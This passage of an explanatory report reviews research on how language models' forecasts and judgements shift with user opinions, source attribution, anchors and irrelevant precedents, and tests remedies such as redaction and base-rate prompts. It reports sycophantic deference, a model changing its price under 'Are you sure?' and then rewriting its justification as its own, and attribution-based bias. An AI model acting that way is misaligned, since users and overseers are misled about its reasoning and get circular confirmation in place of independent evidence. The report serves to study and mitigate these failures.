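In the published figures, the two steps don't always add up to the total. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in all six models, but its share of the total varied widely. GPT-4o-mini's estimates shifted for anybody's opinion and only slightly more for the user's, while the two Llama models' estimates shifted for the user's opinion and barely for the stranger's. The method also affects the total, which fell from 1.16 to 0.51 for the smallest Llama model when Atwell and colleagues sampled each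 estimate five times.

Comparing the user's opinion with a stranger's is an imperfect control. A user who supplies half a negotiation may have been present for it, so it can be sensible to give the user's view more weight than a stranger's. The rational benchmark is stricter because it uses only the evidence and gives the opinion no weight. A model that treated the user's view as weak evidence would therefore count as less rational.

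Atwell and colleagues found that the user's opinion increased the error when a model's answer was already too high and usually reduced it when the answer was too low. This follows almost automatically, since the opinion mostly pushed answers upwards. The size of the errors is more informative. Even without any opinion in the prompt, the six models' answers were typically 20 to 45 points away from their own Bayesian benchmarks. The user's opinion moved most of the models much less than that.

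### Deference to the user or to any source

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether the user has any special influence on a model's answers. They gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) exam questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party. They followed it far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, and a better stated record increased the effect. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

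The researchers also varied the audience, telling the model in one version that the user would see its answer and might reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading, but training on approval could still have left a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on the reader.

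A further test compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a credible source. On half the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the user or source backed the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much better on sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most corrections. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, was 20 points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5.

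Agreeing with the user and following reliable sources also depend on some of the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with the user, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. A separate search for weights that supported following reliable sources found about a third of the same ones. This overlap is real but far from complete, since repeating the original search with new examples found 70–85% of the original weights.

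### Agreement in the flagship models of 2026

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) is a benchmark of sycophancy. The researchers wrote prompts about 349 factual propositions, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. The prompts for each proposition ranged from sceptical to convinced, and the researchers removed any that introduced new evidence. Other language models then read each prompt and each reply and estimated how likely its writer seemed to think the proposition was. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's, times 100. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

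Some prompts were conversational, and others gave the model a task that assumed the proposition was true. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which a false assumption would matter to the user or to others. To help readers interpret the scores, the table shows the gap there would be between a model's forecasts for a user who seems to put the probability at 20% and for one who seems to put it at 80%, if the forecasts were centred on 50%.

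| Model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Forecast gap | Score with a task | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 point | 19 | 13 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 3 points | 17 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 5 points | 18 | 12 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 10 points | 34 | 23 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 11 points | 65 | 42 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 19 points | 70 | 45 points |

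All 18 models in the benchmark scored higher when given a task than in conversation. People often ask for forecasts as part of a task, such as "Write a briefing on the risks of the new ferry route, given what happened to the Titanic." A model that would question the comparison in conversation might accept it in a briefing.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. Fable 5's score of 1 therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The benchmark also measures how much support a reply expresses in prose, and a model's numerical forecast might move by a different amount. Botas and colleagues point out that a model that never changed its answers for any reason would score well.

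### The same text under another name

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by wording or attribution while the facts stay the same. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tests the effect of attribution. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different supposed authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

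When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. When the supposed author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the stated author was changed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were checking the statement against the views they expected its author to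 hold. That would also explain why the effect wasn't always negative. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they supposedly came from China.

These ratings measured agreement with an argument, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. The source of a claim can be a good reason for changing a forecast. A harbour engineer's claim that a pier is failing deserves more weight than a passenger's, because the reader can't check the pier. But the sinking of the Titanic is irrelevant to the ferry's finances no matter who mentions it.

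A price recommendation is somewhat closer to a forecast, because it is a numerical judgement under uncertainty. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each prompt described a product in detail, and most added a suggested price from an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. Claude's recommendations generally moved further when the source was more credible. For GPT, the source mattered mainly when the suggestion matched the price it would have recommended anyway.

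Timing had the largest effect. After Claude had recommended a price, a single follow-up of "Are you sure?" with the suggestion repeated often made it switch almost exactly to the suggested price. It then rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price itself. By contrast, when GPT was given the histories of triumph and disaster, the supporting examples changed but the forecast didn't. Under repeated pressure, Claude accepted most suggestions of $160, which made no economic sense for the product, but usually rejected $10, which was below the $12 production cost. GPT rejected both implausibly high and implausibly low prices.

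### Cues about what the user wants

A prompt can influence a model without containing an opinion or a source. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts suggested a treat, for example by mentioning a gift card or a small reward the user had just earned, while others suggested a routine purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested a treat.

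Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the cues. The cues affected the largest Gemma model about three times as much as they affected the smallest, although the two largest Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model. Turning on reasoning in four Qwen models didn't reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in two of them. The cues had the largest effect when a model had no strong preference without them, which fits the finding that confident models are less affected by anchors.

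One part of the experiment resembles a set of unrelated precedents. Sun and colleagues put eight earlier shopping problems before a question about a different product, and included no choices that the model could copy. When all eight earlier problems suggested routine purchases, seven open-weight models chose the expensive product 49% of the time. When all eight suggested treats, they chose it 74% of the time.

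This is hard to call an error, because the models may be inferring the user's preferences, as Sun and colleagues suggest, and someone who keeps buying treats may well want the better jam. Inferring tastes from the prompt could help with recommendations, but it could distort forecasts, because the user's tastes have no bearing on whether a ferry route will close.

An informal 2025 test varied the wording of a real forecasting question, asking GPT-4o how likely it was that AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policymaker, and half the versions added that the model was trying to reassure them. Adding the aim of reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30% (probably percentage points) for both audiences. The audience's profession made little difference.

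The test is weak evidence because it used one question, one model that is now old and only eight runs per version. "Reassure" is close to an instruction to give a comforting number, so the model may simply have been following it. When the tester repeated the question within one conversation, the reassuring estimates fell and the others rose, so at least part of the difference was unstable.

### Models as risk estimators

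Some researchers now use language models to estimate risks in place of scarce human experts, and the models' estimates can differ from the experts' even when the prompt contains nothing meant to sway them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere, studied how much AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. They calculated risk from the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. For one of their nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them in a Delphi study. Language models playing experts with different backgrounds also made estimates.

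The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the humans'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more and often showed a much smaller effect of AI. As a result, they put the total risk lower, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans.

Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't fix this, because models differ from one another. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts also tracked human experts well on probabilities and less well on counts. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger effects of AI than the humans did in the more advanced scenarios, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to them. But on one task the models gave probabilities of 51–61% and the humans gave 30–39%. We can't tell from either comparison who was right, because nobody has observed the true values. Participants at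 a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered the agreement with human experts promising, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

A shift caused by the prompt could grow in calculations like these, because the factors multiply. If an alarming story about a past attack raised each of the four estimates by 20%, the total risk would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, even though each estimate might look reasonable by itself. In *Scalable Delphi*, the simulated experts' earlier answers also stayed in the conversation, so an early shift could carry over into later estimates.

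### Whether following the user's hint is an error

A model usually can't know why a precedent is in its prompt. People normally mention things because they matter, so it may be reasonable for the model to infer that the user considers the precedent relevant. If a colleague mentioned the Titanic while asking about a ferry route, most listeners would wonder whether the ferry was unsafe.

Under Bayes' rule, the size of the rise this argument justifies depends on how much more often users include such a story when asking about routes that will close than about routes that will survive. If 3 in 1,000 users include one for routes that will close and 2 in 1,000 for routes that will survive, the story multiplies the odds of closure by 1.5 and the forecast should rise from 15% to 21%. A rise to 30% requires a ratio of about 2.4. For the ratio to be that high, users would need to know a good deal about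 the route's prospects and express that knowledge through shipwreck stories instead of mentioning the ticket sales. The argument can therefore justify a small rise, but it is hard to justify a doubling.

The argument also holds only if somebody chose the precedent for this question. In many systems, a search engine retrieved it or it was left over from earlier in the conversation. Its presence then gives little or no information about the route, and a model is wrong to treat it as a hint from the user, though the mistake is understandable if nothing in the prompt shows where the text came from.

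Even a justified shift can mislead the user. Suppose a worried user privately puts the chance of closure at 30% and includes the Titanic story in the prompt. The model would have answered 15% without the story, but it infers the user's worry and answers 25%. The user now thinks a second forecaster roughly agrees, though much of the agreement came from the user's own prompt. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this kind of circular updating can occur without any bias on the user's part, as long as the user believes the answer is independent evidence. A forecast that has absorbed the market price has the same problem. The 15% answer is better for someone who wants a second opinion, though someone who wants the model to use every available clue might prefer 25%.

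Deference is easier to recognise when the answer contradicts the model's reasoning. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes replies in which the reasoning supports one conclusion and the final line gives the opposite. If the model had treated the user's view as evidence, it should have weighed that view in its reasoning and reached the same answer there as in the final line.

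## Ways to keep forecasts steady without losing base rates

If the Titanic paragraph raises a ferry forecast from 15% to 30%, an analyst can remove the paragraph, tell the model to ignore it, ask for the answer in a different form, or adjust the forecast afterwards. The remedy should remove the unjustified shift while still letting the model use evidence from comparable routes. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from similar tasks, and several of the obvious ones made answers worse.

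### Telling the model to ignore the precedent

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun tested the effect of instructing GPT models to ignore a hint. They used twelve questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature would be in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. The prompt for that question included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and an expert's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4's average answers after the two predictions were 12.7 degrees apart. With an added instruction to ignore the expert, the gap was 13.9 degrees.

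Across all twelve questions, GPT-4's median anchoring index was about 0.9 with or without the instruction. It also stayed at about 0.9 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, for general principles first, or for reflection on a first answer.

Showing GPT-4 both experts' predictions worked better. With 60°F and 76°F in the same prompt, it answered 68.5°F on average, close to the 68°F it gave with neither. Lou and Sun found the same on all eight questions where one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other below it. On the remaining four, both predictions pulled the answer in the same direction, and showing them together didn't return it to the original. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 6 with no prediction and 10 with both. A second prediction seems to help only when it pulls the answer in the opposite direction from the first.

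Models newer than GPT-4 also have trouble with such instructions. Jhang gave 90 everyday situations to models from 2026 and asked for the probability of possible outcomes. In other versions, Jhang revealed an outcome and asked what the model would have predicted from the situation alone. People who know the outcome typically give too high a probability, an error called hindsight bias. In some of these versions, Jhang also told the model to set the outcome aside.

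That instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning by 0.9 points, but it didn't restore the original forecasts. In all four configurations where Jhang formally tested this, estimates made with the instruction were lower on average than those made before the model learned the outcome. Gemini's were 4.0 points too low with the instruction and about 3.1 points too low without it, so the instruction moved them further from the original forecasts. A model told to ignore the Titanic might likewise go too low, answering 11% instead of 15%.

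### Asking for more careful thought

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, using their SynAnchors questions. The table shows the share of questions on which an anchor changed the answer, with separate figures for anchors in a comparison ("more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?") and anchors in an irrelevant remark, such as one about a slot machine.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, remark | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, remark |
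|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Adding background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Letting the model revise its answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Having the model set a standard first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |

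Huang and colleagues recommend having the model set a standard for its answer before giving it, because this lowered Llama's overall total from 34.7% to 24.7%. But all of that gain came from the comparisons, and both Llama and Qwen did worse on the irrelevant remarks, which are more like an unrelated precedent. Only 40 questions contained these remarks, so Qwen's rise from 35% to 50% amounts to about six questions and could be partly chance. Further training was the only remedy that improved both models' results on them, and by only a few questions each.

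### Withholding the material

Removing an unrelated precedent from the prompt prevents it from shifting the forecast. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared removing information with asking a model to disregard it. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. Some versions mentioned the applicant's race and gender, and one left them out. Christian and Mazor call a model's answer to the version without these details its blinded answer. A model that ignored race and gender would give the same answer when they were mentioned.

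The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, measured in the log-odds of "yes". If the blinded answer were a 50% chance of "yes", a distance of 1.34 would mean a forecast of 79% or 21%.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
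| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. But the instructions also reduced some of the average differences between racial and gender groups, so they would have seemed helpful if judged only by those averages. A forecasting remedy could likewise remove the average shift over many questions while making individual forecasts less reliable.

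Using a fresh conversation worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a new copy of itself, with no access to the earlier conversation. When they supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, the model usually adopted it, and its answers were closer to the blinded ones than under any of the instructions.

The models were less reliable when they had to do the redacting themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, they used the tool in at most 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 often left in "he" or "she". In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For a forecast, it is therefore safer to have software or a person remove the irrelevant text and to use the fresh copy's answer unchanged.

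An extra call adds expense and delay, but the greater risk is removing something useful. The system can safely remove the Titanic, but it should keep a story about the same company closing a similar route the year before. Removing every past event would also remove the base rate. One compromise is to replace the stories with a count, such as "3 of 20 comparable routes closed within a year", which keeps the frequency and drops the vivid detail. Neither of Christian and Mazor's experiments involved forecasts, so we can only infer how well this would work for them.

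### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve their accuracy by averaging more than one estimate. Jhang tested a version of this in which a model gives five probabilities in one reply, each with a weight, and software calculates the weighted average. In one item, the model read a description of a keen birdwatcher and estimated how likely he was to drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

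The five estimates aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. If a shipwreck story had pushed the model towards 30%, it might give five numbers scattered around 30%, and averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

Jhang's results were mixed:

- In the hindsight test, asking for five estimates almost removed the overcorrection by Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning. Its average gap from the original forecasts went from −4.0 points to +0.5.
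- When the prompt stated that something had happened and then asked for its probability, the answer should have been close to 100%. The average error fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but rose by 10.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B.
- With random numbers as anchors, Qwen3-8B's average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang reports these averages only as descriptions and did not formally test either change.

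A later experiment with four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. One task was to combine a base rate with a test result, and the other was to calculate an overall rate for two groups of different sizes. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Answer format | Base rate and test result | Two groups |
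|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after short written arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

On the base-rate problems, asking for several estimates added 2.7 points of error, and asking for weights added another 2.8. The weights themselves hardly mattered, since replacing the weighted average with a plain one on the same replies changed the error by only 0.05 points. Several estimates did help on the two-group problems, but most of that gain came from Gemma. Short written arithmetic did best on both tasks. It works well when the prompt contains all the numbers needed, but it doesn't determine which past cases belong in the reference class.

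### Asking for a base rate

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes came after the models' training. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the score, with negative numbers meaning better forecasts. Unlike the simpler analysis, the main one allowed for differences between questions and between models. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts.

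| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases would end this way? | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030* | +0.025* |
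| Propose several answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

The two prompts about past frequencies had the best results in both analyses, but the gains were small and significant only in the simpler one. The last two prompts made results worse by about twice as much, and this effect appeared in both analyses.

The Bayesian prompt contained much the same instruction as the prompt to start from the historical frequency, so its poor result is surprising. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing it properly. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, which score very badly when they are wrong. They were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request.

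The warning about anchoring had no clear effect, but these questions contained no anchor, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the warning would help against one.

Another of the 37 prompts did contain unrelated material. It began with sample forecasts of 65% for a question about India's economy, 40% for one about lab-grown meat and 55% for one about foreign-language television. The models' average forecast was 47.2% with this prompt and 45.3% with the plain request, a small move towards the samples' average of 53%. Several other prompts raised the average by at least as much, so this is weak evidence of anchoring.

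In a second round, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. Combining the two frequency prompts improved the Brier score by only 0.004. A prompt written by superforecasters, which had the model work out how its odds would change if certain related statements were true, worsened the score by 0.023.

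In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia (2025) had nine models revise their own forecasting prompts after getting feedback on earlier forecasts. The revisions did not make the models' forecasts more accurate.

More recent evidence suggests the prompt can matter more than this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that scored 70.6 with its own prompt and 65.3 with a simple template from Halawi and colleagues, on a scale where higher is better. The system didn't search for news in either case. The two prompts differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part helped.

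A model asked for a base rate has to recall one or make one up. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past stock returns had fallen in each range. The forecasts became much less coherent when the prompt instead told the model to count the returns itself, start from the proportions and then apply judgement. This supports doing the counting outside the model, although more coherent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

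### A procedure for forecasts with precedents

The evidence suggests a four-step procedure, although some of the steps rest on reasoning alone.

1. Fix the reference class and the base rate before showing the model any story. A person or a program counts the outcomes, and the prompt states the result, such as 3 closures among 20 comparable routes. The model then makes a first forecast, and the software stores it. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment supports supplying the count. The evidence for getting an early answer is mixed, since it helped on famous subjects in Jeripity Venkata's test but often failed to hold Claude to its own price in the experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef. Storing the first forecast at least lets an analyst see how far the model moved.

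2. Require a reason for each precedent's relevance. The reason should name a shared cause that a forecaster could see before the outcome, as oil prices and supply problems were in 2020. This step is only reasoned. A model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so it helps to ask for a weight as well. If somebody argues that a closure by the same company should count as two ordinary cases, the similarity formula gives (3 + 2) / (20 + 2), or 22.7%. A forecast of 30% would then need some further justification.

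3. Add opposing precedents. The nearest test is Lou and Sun's use of two opposing numbers, on twelve questions. Extending it to stories is reasoning, and balance is harder to judge for them. One closure next to one survival looks fair but suggests a 50% chance when the base rate is 15%. A random sample from the reference class would avoid this, since about 17 in 20 of its stories would be survivals. If that makes the prompt too long, the count from step 1 can do the same job.

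4. Combine the forecasts outside the model. Separate calls see different material, and software averages their answers with fixed weights. Researchers have tested this with market prices, as in MixMCP, but they haven't shown that it removes the effect of a precedent. If every call includes the same shipwreck, the average will include its effect too.

The order matters most in the first step, choosing the reference class, because a dramatic story already in the conversation can influence that choice. A model that has just read about the Titanic might count famous maiden voyages instead of island ferry routes, and careful arithmetic afterwards wouldn't correct that.

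### A paired test

An analyst can test a model or a remedy by putting different text before the same question. The numbers below are invented, and each forecast represents the average of several runs in fresh conversations.

| Text before the question | Forecast | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | −1.73 |
| Neutral filler of equal length | 16% | −1.66 |
| An unrelated disaster | 24% | −1.15 |
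| An unrelated success | 11% | −2.09 |

The filler moved the forecast by one point, which is the effect of making the prompt longer. Compared with the filler, the disaster story raised the forecast by 8 points and the success story lowered it by 5. In log-odds, the two effects are closer in size, at 0.51 and 0.43. Log-odds suit this comparison because evidence of a given strength moves them by the same amount wherever the forecast starts, while it moves the forecast by fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%.

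The forecasts after the two stories differ by 0.94 in log-odds, so the odds of closure were about 2.6 times as high after the disaster as after the success. Neither story is evidence about the route, so the difference should be zero. One question isn't enough to judge a model, because a particular disaster might suggest something relevant. The analyst should use several disasters and successes across dozens of questions.

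Averaging the log-odds after the two stories gives −1.62, or a forecast of 16.5%. This is close to the 15% the model gave with no story only because the two stories shifted the forecast by about the same amount in opposite directions. If the success story had left the forecast at 16%, the average would have been 19.7%. An analyst who can remove the stories should do so and use the 15%. Averaging is more useful when the story is part of a document the model needs for other reasons, and the analyst can't cleanly remove it but can add an opposing one.

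The test also needs a control with a relevant precedent, to catch a model whose forecast never changes. Suppose every version of the prompt states that 3 of 20 comparable routes closed. The control version adds five more routes, chosen without regard to their outcomes, all of which closed. The forecast should then rise from 15% to 32% (8 in 25), an increase of 0.98 in log-odds. Adding only one closed route could also work, but the forecast should then rise only to 19%, which is harder to distinguish from random variation.

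The next table, also invented, applies both parts of the test.

| Model | Gap between unrelated disaster and success | Rise after five relevant closures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.98 |
| The model above | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The same model, told to ignore past events | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| A model that never moves | 0 | 0 |

Telling the model to ignore past events removes about two-thirds of the unjustified gap, but it also removes about two-thirds of the justified rise, leaving the forecast at 20% when it should be 32%. The model becomes less responsive to all precedents and no better at distinguishing the ones that matter. A more selective remedy would shrink the unjustified gap and keep the figure for the justified rise close to 0.98.
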